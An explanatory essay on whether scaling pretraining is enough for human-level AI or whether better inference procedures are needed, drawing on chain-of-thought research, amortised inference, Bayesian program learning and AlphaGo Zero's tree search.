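# Is scaling pretraining enough for human-level AI, or are better inference algorithms needed?

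## What does it mean to say that scaling pretraining is not enough?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers train it in two main stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text across a large body of data. Further training then teaches it to answer questions, write code or carry out tasks. For years the most dependable way to get a more capable model was to scale up pretraining. Since the mid-2010s some researchers have argued that this will not be enough to reach human-level intelligence, because knowing a great deal is different from having a good procedure for working out answers from that knowledge. Others reply that a large enough network learns such procedures on its own, or can do without them. The arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which write at length before they answer, gave both sides new evidence but also made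 it less clear what they disagreed about.

### What pretraining produces

Pretraining works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network receives a stretch of text and gives every token in its vocabulary (on the order of 100,000) a probability of coming next. The training program then adjusts the network's parameters, the strengths of its internal connections, to make the token that actually came next slightly more likely. Repeating this for token after token takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 100 experts. The resulting network, before any other training, is called the base model.

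The score for each guess is its surprise, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the true token. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thinking through how pretraining vs RL learn* gives the example of "The sky is". If the network gave "blue" a probability of 0.001%, the surprise is about 11.5, in natural logarithms; at 50%, it is about 0.7. The average surprise over text the network never saw in training is the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, puts the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, and about 0.76 for a recent model, both measured on OpenAI's own code. If those are natural logarithms too, the typical probability on the right token rose from 37% to 47%. Some of any text is unpredictable, so nobody knows how much further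 that probability can rise.

Loss measures only the base model, so it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, as Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in a reply to Pachocki (Kaplan 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Two models can therefore have the same loss and still differ widely in ability. GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904 in Kaplan's figures, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

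Scaling pretraining means increasing the number of parameters, the amount of data and the training computation, which is roughly proportional to the product of the other two. Loss falls smoothly and predictably as these grow, so companies can estimate how much a bigger run will lower it. Before GPT-5, each GPT release was roughly a hundred times the size of the last, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

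To say that scaling pretraining is not enough is to say that it would fall short of human-level AI even if data and chips were plentiful. People sometimes confuse this with the claim that scaling is running out. The hosts in Lee's *Nathan Lambert on the rise of "thinking" language models* recount an example of the second claim. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a conference in December 2024 that pretraining as we know it was ending because developers had used up the text on the internet.

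### One sum, worked four ways

We can work out ((7 + 9) × 4 − 6) × 8 by hand, keeping only the remainder on division by 11 after each operation. 7 + 9 is 16, which leaves 5; 5 × 4 is 20, which leaves 9; 9 − 6 is 3; and 3 × 8 is 24, which leaves 2.

A model that must answer immediately has a single pass, in which the input runs through the network's layers once and yields one token. All four operations have to happen inside that pass. That may be possible, because a pass has stages of its own. *Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025) probed an open model, LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, while it added multi-digit numbers. The network's internal activity first revealed the form of the problem, then features of the computation, then the digits of the result, and, near the output, the token to print. But developers fix the number of layers when they design the network, so a sum with twenty operations gets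 the same layers as a sum with four.

*Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager et al., 2025) tested eight frontier models on calculations with numbers of up to 15 significant digits. With little or no written reasoning, the models added very well, but none scored above 60% on multiplication or division. The score is roughly the share of leading digits a model got right.

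A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that the model writes before its answer. Each step becomes part of the model's input. In a sum modulo 11, for example, once the model has written that 7 + 9 leaves 5, the next line needs only one more easy operation. Each written token takes another pass through the layers, so a long sum can get more computation than a short one. Kreitner and colleagues saw models use between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on one hard calculation. How much the written steps help also depends on the task. In the experiments in *When does Chain-of-Thought Help* (2026), they helped much more with chains of modular additions when every step added the same number than when the numbers differed.

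Models write useful chains of thought more reliably after reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems, a program marks the results, and training makes the successful attempts likelier. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained in this way, mostly on tasks with checkable answers, to write long chains of thought. The marks carry little information, since an attempt may run to tens of thousands of tokens and earn only a pass or fail. According to a calculation from Dwarkesh Podcast, if the model succeeds with probability *p*, each mark carries at most −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*) of information. With logarithms to base 2, this is one bit when *p* is a half and about a hundredth of a bit when *p* is one in a thousand. A model therefore learns little from reinforcement learning on problems that the base model almost never solves, so even people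 who think pretraining is not enough need a good base model to start from.

The model can also attempt the sum many times and use a verifier, which is a program, proof checker or trained model that judges whether a candidate answer is right. If each written step is right nine times in ten, all four are right about 66% of the time. With three independent attempts and a perfect verifier to pick out a correct one, the success rate rises to 96%. Search wastes less work because it scores partial answers and continues from the best of them, so one bad line does not ruin the whole attempt. Even blind guessing would do well on this sum, since there are only eleven possible answers and 32 guesses would satisfy the same verifier 95% of the time. With a 15-digit answer, blind guessing would almost never work, and success would depend mostly on the model's sense of which answers are likely. Checking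 a sum also takes about as much effort as doing it, so verifiers are better suited to proofs and computer programs, which a proof checker or a set of tests can judge with little effort.

### The two senses of "inference"

Engineers use "inference" to mean running a trained model, whatever goes on inside it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the word the same way. In this sense, a model that recites a memorised answer is doing inference.

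In statistics, inference means working out which answers are likely, given what one already knows and the evidence in the case at hand. The modular sum shows how much inference can remain once the knowledge is in place. The knowledge needed fits into three tables, for adding, subtracting and multiplying the numbers from 0 to 10, with 363 entries in all. There are about 10³¹ possible sums with twenty operations bracketed in the same pattern. Someone with the tables knows enough to answer any of them, but still has to work each one out. A sum is an extreme case because the tables settle its answer, whereas a doctor with a list of symptoms can only infer which diagnoses are likely. The early argument that better inference was the missing piece concerned inference in this second, statistical sense.

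When models answered immediately, the two senses of "inference" could be kept separate. Running a model had a cost per token, but there was little to decide about how to run it. Once models began to write thousands of tokens per question, somebody had to decide how many tokens to generate, whether to use them for one long attempt or many short ones, and which attempts to keep. Those are decisions about an inference procedure in the statistician's sense, meaning any method for getting from a question and stored knowledge to an answer. Accordingly, *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of search methods for language models, treats running a model as a search through partial lines of reasoning, an optimisation that starts afresh with each problem.

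Wei and colleagues also distinguish two uses of "reward". Reinforcement learning uses it to make lasting changes to a model's parameters, while search uses it to guide work on the current problem without changing the model. But developers can train a network on solutions found by slow search until it produces similar ones quickly, which is called amortised inference. This makes it hard to distinguish a better network from a better procedure, because a later network may have learned to do what now requires search.

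### Weak, middle and strong claims

"Scaling pretraining is not enough" can mean at least three things, each asking for more than the one before.

- The weak claim is that human-level intelligence needs more computation at answer time than a single pass per answer. The model must have room to write out the sum, or to try it several times.
- The middle claim is that room is not enough. Developers must also train the model to use it, because pretraining and a prompt asking for step-by-step work do not suffice.
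- The strong claim is that written reasoning falls short even in a model trained for it, and that an inference procedure of another kind is needed. One candidate is planning with a world model, a learned model of how situations change, which a system can query to predict the results of its actions.

The opposing claim to all of these is that scaled pretraining is enough. Taken literally, it means that a big enough network would simply answer. Pachocki's version, which has the most weight behind it in 2026, is subtler. In OpenAI's essay, pretraining creates the abilities, and prompting, finetuning and reinforcement learning are forms of elicitation, which brings out abilities the base model already has. Pachocki grants the weak claim when he says that chain-of-thought reasoning has drastically increased what models can do without lowering their loss. His position is even compatible with the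 middle claim as worded, because training a model to reason could be indispensable and still add nothing the base model lacked. Much of the disagreement between his position and the middle claim is about which stage deserves the credit. That may not matter to someone who only wants to know what to build, but it matters more to forecasters and to anyone who hopes to limit AI progress by limiting one of the stages.

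### Impossible without, or far more expensive without

"Not enough" is ambiguous in a second way, which causes more confusion than the first. It may mean that no pretrained network, however large, could reach human-level performance in a single pass, or that one could but would require an impractical amount of resources.

The universal approximation theorem, which *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) traces to 1989, shows that neural networks can in principle represent any continuous function. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the right parameters, and the network may have to be enormous. A network could memorise the answers to all of the about 13 million sums of the same pattern as the one above, but memorising 10³¹ answers is infeasible. A network that has learned a shortcut would need far less room, so the practical question is which shortcuts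 training finds and how many layers they take.

Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) illustrate the difference best in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*. They put a small model inside a search program, then trained a second model, the student, on records of the search to see whether it could solve the problems alone. On bracket-matching and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, a student of the same size as the original model could not match the search program, however they varied the data and the training. Larger students could. On sums modulo 11 like the one above, a model that had learned to write longer chains of steps matched, and then beat, a model that wrote shorter chains with verifier-guided search. The pattern held in competition mathematics, where search with a 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 43.6% accuracy using 85 calls to the model. A student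 of equal size, writing its answer in one go, levelled off near 36%, while a student of 4 billion parameters matched the search program.

These results measure how far extra calls to a model can substitute for a larger model. In that last experiment, calling a small model 85 times helped about as much as making it a little over twice as large. Gai and colleagues also prove a limit of the other sort. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, no network of fixed depth that writes only a short chain of thought can tell, for every possible map of one-way links, whether a route leads from one point to another. This limit holds only if the maps can be arbitrarily large, since some large enough network could solve the problem for maps up to any given size.

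Poor performance in a single pass can also come from how the input is encoded. Kreitner and colleagues suspected that models multiply badly partly because ordinary tokenisation splits numbers into pieces. When they encoded each number as one token carrying its binary digits, even small models learned basic arithmetic almost perfectly, so the failures at multiplication did not reflect a limit on what one pass can do.

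Most of the evidence in this dispute is about exchange rates, meaning how much more one method costs than another for the same result. These rates can still determine what gets built. If solving a problem in a single pass costs a million times as much as writing out the solution, nobody will build a system that does it, and the weak claim is true in practice. But the rates change with hardware, data and training methods, so a conclusion drawn from them may stop being true.

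### Human-level by what measure?

If human-level AI is defined by test scores, leading models have largely reached it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by late 2025 they scored over 90% on a broad set of undergraduate exam questions and over 80% on graduate-level science questions. The remaining dispute under this definition is mostly about how much of the rise came from pretraining and how much from reasoning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's capabilities index began to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared.

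Paid work is a harder standard. The same international report said that AI agents could not yet manage the complex tasks and long-term planning that many jobs involve. Such judgements go out of date quickly. The report also listed mathematics problems that require novel insight among the things AI could not do, but by November OpenAI was describing its models' answers to open problems as groundbreaking. Under this definition the weak claim is close to trivial, because a model cannot complete a week's project in a single pass, so the middle and strong claims are the interesting ones.

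A third definition makes intelligence the ability to learn new things from little data. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The sample efficiency black hole* estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many. By this measure, a model has not obviously become more intelligent if it improves by training on more data, or through reinforcement learning that may take hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task. However, since GPT-3, pretraining has given models the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, with no further training. It is unclear whether this counts as the same ability. If it does not, AI may still need a better way of learning, which neither a larger base model nor a longer chain of thought would provide.

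## Why did researchers come to think that better inference was the missing piece?

In 2015, people usually complained that neural networks needed too much data. Networks had begun to rival people at labelling photographs and playing simple video games, but only after seeing hundreds of pictures of each object or playing each game for weeks. Some cognitive scientists thought people need less data because they build models of how things work and then reason from those models. But reasoning from a rich model is slow, and researchers looking for a faster way to do it came to see better inference as the missing piece.

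### Learning Frostbite in twenty minutes

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) was the fullest early statement of this view. It contrasts learning as pattern recognition with learning as model-building. In pattern recognition, a system finds features that predict the right label or the best move. In model-building, it builds a model of what causes what, which it can then use to explain what it sees, imagine how things might have gone otherwise, and plan.

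One of their test cases is Frostbite, a 1983 Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. DQN, a DeepMind program that learned Atari games from the pixels and the score, practised Frostbite for 924 hours and still scored less than a tenth of what a professional player managed after about two hours. Improved versions later reached 83% and 96% of the professional's score, but after only two hours of play the 83% version was below 3.5%. Pressing buttons at random gets about 1.5%. Two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and matched the professional within about 20 minutes of practice.

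The comparison is unequal because the two authors already knew about birds, ice and video games, while DQN started with no knowledge. Lake and colleagues agree, and say that a machine that learns like a person would need similar knowledge before it starts.

Their argument about goals bears more directly on inference. Someone who can play Frostbite can also try to get the lowest possible score, beat a friend by only a little, or touch every floe exactly once. DQN would need retraining for each of these goals, because it has learned only which moves tend to raise the score. Lake and colleagues conjecture that people keep their model of the game separate from the goal, so a new goal requires new planning but little or no new learning.

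### One example of a letter

The main experiment behind the paper used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. In Omniglot's best-known test, a person or program sees one image of an unfamiliar character and has to find another drawing of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. People get at most 4.5% of these wrong, according to *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019), a review of the first three years of results.

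The team's own system, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), represents each character as a small program for drawing it. The program specifies the strokes, the smaller movements within each stroke, and how the strokes join. Given a new character, BPL searches for drawing programs that are likely to have produced the image. All the systems first trained on other alphabets, and the error rates in the 2019 review depend heavily on how many alphabets they trained on.

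| System | Error after 30 alphabets | Error after 5 alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.0% to 4.3% |
| Simple convolutional network | 13.5% | 23.2% |
| Prototypical network (2017) | 13.7% | about 30% |

BPL could also draw new examples of a character. Judges trying to tell these from human drawings were right 52% of the time, about the same as guessing.

Networks did catch up with BPL at recognition. One that compared two images through repeated glances got the error down to 1.5%, after training on rotated and distorted copies of the characters as well as the originals. *Local Contrast Learning* (2018) reported an error of 1.1%, against 3.3% for BPL. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) still credited BPL with the record among methods that train without altered copies, so which method is best depends partly on whether such copies are allowed. In their review, Lake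 and colleagues objected that most of the networks did only one of Omniglot's five tasks, while BPL did all five.

The Omniglot experiment is good evidence that a better model saves data, but it does not isolate the effect of better inference. BPL had two advantages unrelated to how it searched. Its designers built in the idea that characters consist of pen strokes, and they trained it on recordings of people drawing, whereas the networks saw only finished images. The team credits BPL's success to compositionality (making new concepts out of reusable parts), causality (modelling how the ink got onto the page) and learning to learn (using old characters to work out what new ones are likely to be like). All three describe the model and what it learned beforehand.

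Better inference matters because using a rich model takes a lot of computation. Lake and colleagues point out that calculating a probability for every possible drawing program is usually infeasible, and that even finding one good program often is too. Yet people take in a new scene in a fraction of a second. Lake and colleagues suggest amortised inference, in which a network learns to predict what the slow search would find. They see something similar in habits, which begin as deliberate plans and become automatic with practice. A network that reuses its shortcuts should give correlated answers to different problems, and they cite some evidence of such correlations in people.

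### Was a tool missing?

A 2015 online argument about AI safety centered on a similar question. One participant compared AI to expert systems, programs of the 1970s that reasoned from databases of handwritten facts using many improvised rules. Before Judea Pearl and others developed probabilistic graphical models, the builders of expert systems could have concluded that reasoning about an uncertain world would always be a mess of special cases. Graphical models record what depends on what and come with clear rules for updating beliefs, and they made a whole class of improvised methods obsolete. The participant suggested that AI might still need a few more ideas as important as that one. For example, nobody could yet write down a procedure that would reliably build a model of the world at several levels of detail.

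Another participant disputed the history, saying that graphical models had displaced expert systems in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, while neural networks were now displacing them almost everywhere. He also thought that efficient approximations to a simple ideal method tend to be much more complicated than the ideal. If so, it may be easier to train such an approximation than to design one.

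In the 2017 essay *Strong AI Isn't Here Yet*, Constantin expected human-level AI to need a conceptual breakthrough. To learn from pictures that all men are mortal, for example, a system must first be able to pick out men. It can group similar 64-by-64-pixel images, but that doesn't determine which 128-by-128-pixel images belong in the same group. A real concept must still apply when the raw data changes in this way, and Constantin thought nobody knew how to give a machine one. Constantin added that neural networks are a restricted kind of probabilistic model, so if researchers can't solve a problem with probabilistic models in general, they can't solve it with neural networks either, except where the networks' greater size and speed help.

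That exception mattered a great deal, because language models now handle sentences like "All men are mortal" although nobody first worked out how concepts work. Constantin had considered this possibility and found it unlikely, comparing it to curing cancer "by accident" by combining huge amounts of biological data. This was a reasonable hunch, but only a hunch. Constantin also predicted that AI would need at least some minor advances in network design, which has held up better. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared the same year.

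The psychologist Gary Marcus listed open-ended inference among ten problems with neural networks (Marcus 2018, in *Deep Learning*). Programs of the time could often answer a question if the passage they were given stated the answer, but they did far worse when they had to combine several sentences or add background knowledge. When researchers added distracting sentences to the passages, the average accuracy of 16 models fell from 75% to 36%.

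Marcus put most weight on a different problem, which he had demonstrated in 1997. He trained small networks to copy a number, written in binary, from input to output. Networks that had seen only even numbers could copy some new even numbers but no odd ones. For example, they turned 15 into 14. Even numbers in binary always end in 0, so the last digit of the output had been 0 in every training example, and the networks kept it at 0. A person would guess that the rule was to copy the number. The error was in what the networks had learned, so running them for longer would not have helped.

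Language models now easily answer some of the questions on which Marcus thought deep learning had little to offer, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. But he conceded that with infinite data and computing power there might be little need for any other technique, so his argument was about what networks could do with realistic resources. Those resources have grown enormously since 2018.

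### Knowledge plus inference

By 2023 language models clearly had general knowledge, and critics complained instead that they were unreliable. That year Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his student Edward Hu made the clearest case for better inference in *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*. They accept that scaling works very well, but doubt that it will make models reason reliably. As one piece of evidence, they cite the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that turned up many tasks on which larger models do worse. This is weak evidence, because the contest asked people to find such tasks, but their main argument does not depend on it.

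Bengio and Hu define reasoning as knowledge, stored in a world model, plus inference. Inference means finding the modes, or peaks, of P(solution | query, knowledge), the probability of each possible solution given the question and what the system knows. A solution can include an explanation as well as the answer.

An invented example shows why this is hard. Suppose a doctor is considering 30 diseases, and a patient may have any combination of them. The doctor's knowledge is a table of how often each disease causes each of 50 symptoms, and how common each disease is, which comes to 1,530 numbers. The query is the patient's symptoms, *s*. A solution is a list, *d*, of the diseases the patient has. By Bayes' rule,

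P(*d* | *s*) = P(*s* | *d*) P(*d*) / Σ P(*s* | *d′*) P(*d′*),

where the sum runs over every possible list *d′*.

The simplest form of exact inference scores every possible list of diseases. With 30 diseases there are about a billion lists. With 60 diseases the table only doubles, but the number of lists rises to about 10¹⁸. A computer that scored a billion lists a second would need more than 36 years for one patient. Bengio and Hu make the same point with Go, which has a few simple rules but takes a very large network to play at champion level.

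Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids scoring everything. It starts with some list of diseases and changes one entry at random. If the new list *d′* is more probable than the old list *d*, the procedure moves to it. If the new list is less probable, it moves there only some of the time, with probability

P(*s* | *d′*) P(*d′*) / [P(*s* | *d*) P(*d*)].

Each step takes little computation because the enormous sum cancels out. Over a long enough run, the procedure visits each list in proportion to its probability, so it visits the modes most often. But the run may have to be very long, particularly when two good explanations have little in common and every list between them is improbable, and each new patient needs a new run.

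Amortised inference does most of the computation during training. Researchers can generate imaginary patients from the table of diseases by drawing some diseases at their usual rates, then drawing the symptoms they cause. A network trained on millions of these patients learns to guess the diseases from the symptoms, and can then diagnose a real patient almost immediately. If training takes *T* seconds, a search takes *c* seconds per patient and the network takes *a*, training saves time overall after *T* / (*c* − *a*) patients. For a search that takes 1,000 seconds, a network that takes one second and a training run of a million seconds, that is about 1,001 patients. The network is less accurate than the search, especially on rare combinations that hardly came up in training.

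Bengio and Hu favour amortisation. They rule out MCMC and classical search as the main method because an animal in danger has no time for a long search. They compare relying on search alone to skipping school and working out every answer from scratch. A scientist with two decades of practice at solving problems answers hard ones much faster.

Bengio and Hu want to keep the world model and the inference machine separate because the two have different requirements. The world model has to be learned from limited real data, so it should be compact and made of pieces that apply in many situations. The inference machine should be very large, because a larger network gives a better approximation. A network that large would normally risk overfitting, which means fitting accidents of its training data. But the world model can supply as many imaginary cases as the developers have the computing power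 to generate, much as the disease table supplies patients. A language model uses one network for both jobs and learns both from the same text. Bengio and Hu suspect that it therefore ends up with an overcomplicated picture of the world, and that this is partly why it sometimes fails in new situations.

Separation would also make mistakes easier to find and correct. If an epidemic makes one disease ten times as common, the doctor changes one number in the table, and MCMC uses the new number from the next patient on. An amortised network keeps using the old number until somebody retrains it, but they can use the table to generate new training cases and check its answers.

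Bengio and Hu argue against relying on scale, but their proposal still needs a great deal of it, because the inference machine is itself a huge neural network and most of the computation goes into training it. Their candidate is the generative flow network, which builds a solution in small steps, such as adding one atom at a time to a molecule, and learns to produce a variety of good solutions. In the shorter term, they suggest getting language models to generate an "inner voice" that partly explains the text around it. This is close to the chain of thought in later reasoning models.

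### Thinking for longer

In another version of the argument, more of the computation happens when the system answers. A blogger proposed it with very low confidence in 2020, soon after OpenAI announced GPT-3. It starts from the idea that the brain recognises things by looking for a model that could have generated them. To read a handwritten digit, a program could keep ten models, one for how people draw each digit, and find the one that best explains the image. The brain would do this with a vast stock of models that it can combine, such as "purple" and "jar" to recognise a purple jar.

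On this view, a longer search can find a better answer, as when someone stares at a photograph for a minute before spotting a camouflaged animal. The view also explains how knowledge can be simple but hard to use. For example, predicting what an arrangement of lenses will do is much easier than finding the arrangement that makes a better microscope. A network that produced the design directly from the requirements would have to be extremely complicated, but a search can reuse a simple model that predicts what each arrangement will do.

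GPT-3 has 96 layers, and the blogger argued that any search within a single forward pass must fit within those layers. Readers objected that a model could use its own output as scratch paper. He replied that it would use many of its layers to reabsorb what it had written and have few left to build on it, so ideas more than a step or two beyond the training data would have to be added to its parameters. Reasoning models' long chains of thought have since weakened that reply. In 2023 he added a note saying readers should not assume he still agreed with the essay.

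### The case for learning it all

One early response to Lake and colleagues accepted their two parts but combined them the other way round. In *Designing an animal-like brain*, Andrew Gelman, a Bayesian statistician with some sympathy for their view, describes a comment he offered to the journal that was publishing their paper. He suggested letting black-box learning algorithms solve the problems and adding a Bayesian model on top to make sense of what they produced. The editors had no room for the comment, so the idea stayed a short proposal on his blog. It resembles today's reasoning models more than BPL does, because they too work with the output of a network that nobody designed piece by piece, although nothing in them is explicitly Bayesian.

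The reinforcement-learning researcher Rich Sutton gave a more sweeping reply in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton 2019). He writes that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision tried to build in human knowledge, and that in the long run general methods that could use more computation beat them. He lists "space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries" among the things researchers should stop building in. Objects and agents are close to what Lake and colleagues meant by intuitive physics and intuitive psychology. But Lake and colleagues had said that they did not mind whether a machine learned these things or started with them, so the disagreement is milder than it looks. Sutton's argument applies more clearly to BPL, which has pen strokes built in.

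Sutton's essay names two methods, search and learning, that keep improving with more computation. His first example is the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, mainly by massive search. So although people often cite the essay in favour of larger networks, it doesn't favour pretraining over inference. It also doesn't establish that any general method will solve any problem given enough computation. Sutton's examples show which methods won in a few fields over several decades, and the winning methods changed during that time.

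The writer Gwern argued more directly that learning could be enough (Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*). The strong scaling hypothesis holds that once researchers have a network design that scales, they can simply train larger versions, and ever more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on so much varied data. Gwern contrasts this with a weak scaling hypothesis, attributed to DeepMind, on which researchers still have to find the right algorithm for each part of the mind before scaling it up. (These labels have nothing to do with the weak and strong claims about inference, which belong to the other side of the dispute.)

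OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. It was 117 times the size of GPT-2, and it could learn new tasks from its prompt, though nobody had designed it to. Gwern explains this ability as amortised Bayesian inference. Because the task keeps changing across the enormous variety of text in the training data, the network is pushed to learn a quick, general way of working out what the current task is. On this account, pretraining itself produces a system that can do inference, so nobody has to build one separately.

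Gwern also explains why predicting text well should require so much understanding. A program that guesses blindly needs 8 bits per character. Knowing how common each letter is brings that down to about 5, and at about 2 the sentences a model generates start to make sense. Humans manage roughly 0.7. Each later gain is tiny on average but requires more understanding. Always getting "he" and "she" right, for example, saves less than 0.02 bits per character. The last fractions of a bit depend on skills such as keeping track of who is alive or following a plot with a dozen schemers. In Gwern's view, a model that predicted every text as well as a person can would need to understand what a person understands.

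That conclusion is hard to resist, but it applies only to a model that has already reached such a low loss. Gwern admits that the argument had always felt like a magic trick. Reaching that loss might require more text than exists, vastly bigger networks, or a different design. The training signal could also be too weak. Suppose that one character in 10,000 depends on a real deduction, and that a model which can't make the deduction wastes 5 bits there. Its average loss is then only 0.0005 bits per character higher. Training may produce many easier improvements before that one. GPT-3 persuaded Gwern because its loss kept falling as predicted and new abilities kept appearing. Those were good reasons to expect both trends to continue, but they did not show how far.

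### Where the computation has to happen

The argument for better inference begins with the claim that knowing a subject's rules is different from knowing the answers to its questions. The disease table and Bengio and Hu's example of Go both make this very hard to deny.

It then claims that getting from the rules to the answers takes a lot of computation. This is usually true, but the number of possible solutions is a poor guide to how much is needed. If no two diseases in the table shared a symptom, the doctor could consider the diseases one at a time, and 30 small calculations would replace a billion. Good players and doctors presumably know many such shortcuts, and a network can learn shortcuts too.

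The argument so far does not establish the next claim, that a scaled-up pretrained network fails to do the necessary computation, because that computation can happen at several points. Amortisation moves it into training, where Bengio and Hu want most of it. People did some of it before training began, and a network that learns from their textbooks, proofs and case reports gets the results of centuries of inference without repeating the work. The rest can happen when the question arrives, inside a single pass, in written reasoning or in a separate search program.

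How much of the work can move into training depends on how much solving old problems helps with new ones. Fifty symptoms can combine in about 10¹⁵ ways, so no network could train on every possible patient, but most patients resemble earlier ones closely enough for a network to generalise. Recovering a long random password from its scrambled form is the opposite extreme. The scrambling rule may be public and a guess takes almost no time to check, but as far as anyone knows, solving a million earlier cases doesn't help with the next one. Proving a new theorem or planning a company's next year lies somewhere between these extremes, but this argument doesn't establish where.

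The argument for a separate world model is that it would be easier to update and check, even if inference took no compute. But Bengio and Hu allow the world model to be a neural network, and as a short-term step they propose encouraging language models to organise their knowledge in a more modular way. A single network might therefore learn much of the separation they want. Experiments are needed to test whether training produces this separation and to measure how much search at answer time still helps. Go is a convenient place to start because its rules are exact and the same network can play with or without search.

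## What do game-playing programs show about search and larger networks?

In 2017, DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules alone and soon played far better than any person. It combines a neural network with a search procedure that runs the network many times before each move. DeepMind could measure how much the search added by turning it off and letting the network choose a move in a single pass.

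### How AlphaGo Zero chooses a move

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a network that takes a board position and produces a policy and a value. The policy is a probability for each possible move and serves as a first guess at what to play. The value, from −1 to 1, predicts who will win.

Monte Carlo tree search uses the network's policy and value to build a tree of possible continuations. The name comes from earlier programs, which evaluated positions by playing random games to the end. AlphaGo Zero uses the network's value instead. For each move in the tree, the program stores the policy's probability *P*, the number of visits *N*, and *Q*, the average value of the positions it has reached through that move. It then runs 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation has three steps.

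1. Selection: starting from the current position, the program repeatedly follows the move with the highest *Q* + *U* until it reaches the edge of the tree. *U* is a bonus equal to *c* × *P* × √(total visits to all moves in that position) / (1 + *N*), where *c* is a constant. It favours moves that the policy rates highly and the search has rarely tried.
2. Expansion and evaluation: the program runs the network once on the position it has reached. The policy supplies *P* for each move from there, and the value says how promising the position is.
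3. Backing up: the program goes back along the path, adding 1 to each *N* and including the new value in each *Q*.

After the last simulation, it plays the move with the most visits.

Suppose that a position has three moves, A, B and C, with policy probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and that *c* is 1. After nine simulations the program has visited A six times, with an average value of 0.2, and B three times, with an average of 0.1. It has never visited C, whose *Q* starts at 0. A has the highest score, so the tenth simulation follows A, but it reaches a strong reply by the opponent, worth −0.9. A's average falls to 0.04, which leaves B with the highest score. The eleventh simulation therefore follows B and returns a value of 0.1. C now has the highest score, so the twelfth simulation follows C.

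| Move | *Q* + *U* after 9 simulations | After 10 | After 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| B | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.33 |

If C turns out to be an excellent move, most of the remaining simulations will go to it. The search can therefore overturn the network's first guess, but it also depends on that guess. A Go position can have more than 300 legal moves, and without a policy to narrow them down, the program would waste most of its simulations.

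Silver and colleagues rated the final version of the program on the Elo scale, where a player rated 200 points above another wins about 75% of their games. The program was rated 5,185 with five seconds of search per move, and its network alone was rated 3,055. Taken literally, that gap means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the program with search, although ratings so far apart depend on games against players in between.

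The network alone was still nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in 2015, which scored 3,144 while searching on 176 graphics chips. Better networks also made the searching program stronger. In a separate comparison, a more modern network design added over 600 points, and merging the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more.

### Search as a teacher

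AlphaGo Zero's search also produces its training data. If C ends up with 1,200 of the 1,600 visits, training pushes the policy's probability for C from 10% towards 75%. Training also pushes the value towards the actual result of the game. For each position, it reduces

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*,

where *z* is the result (1 or −1), *v* is the network's value, π is each move's share of the visits and *p* is the policy's probability for it. (There is also a small penalty on large parameters.) The improved network then guides a better search, which provides better targets for the next round. Researchers call this loop expert iteration, with the search as the expert and the network as the apprentice. It is amortised inference, as Bengio and Hu wanted, except that the slow search improves along with the network that imitates it.

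After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. DeepMind soon applied almost the same method to chess and shogi in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) and called the result AlphaZero.

Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network to predict human moves, which is the closest thing in Go to pretraining a language model. It predicted professionals' moves more accurately than the self-taught network did (54% against 49%). But the self-taught player became better at Go within 24 hours of training, partly because the other network had learned to imitate amateurs.

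The self-taught network was slow to learn ladders, which are long forced sequences of captures that can run right across the board. Human beginners learn them almost immediately, probably because people can easily follow a ladder one stone at a time, whereas a network has to compute where it ends within a fixed number of layers.

### The exchange rate in Hex

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much training it takes to replace search during play in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 snapshots of them during training and played the snapshots against each other. Over most of the range, a player with twice its opponent's training computation won about two-thirds of the games. Each step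 up in board size multiplied the training needed for perfect play by seven.

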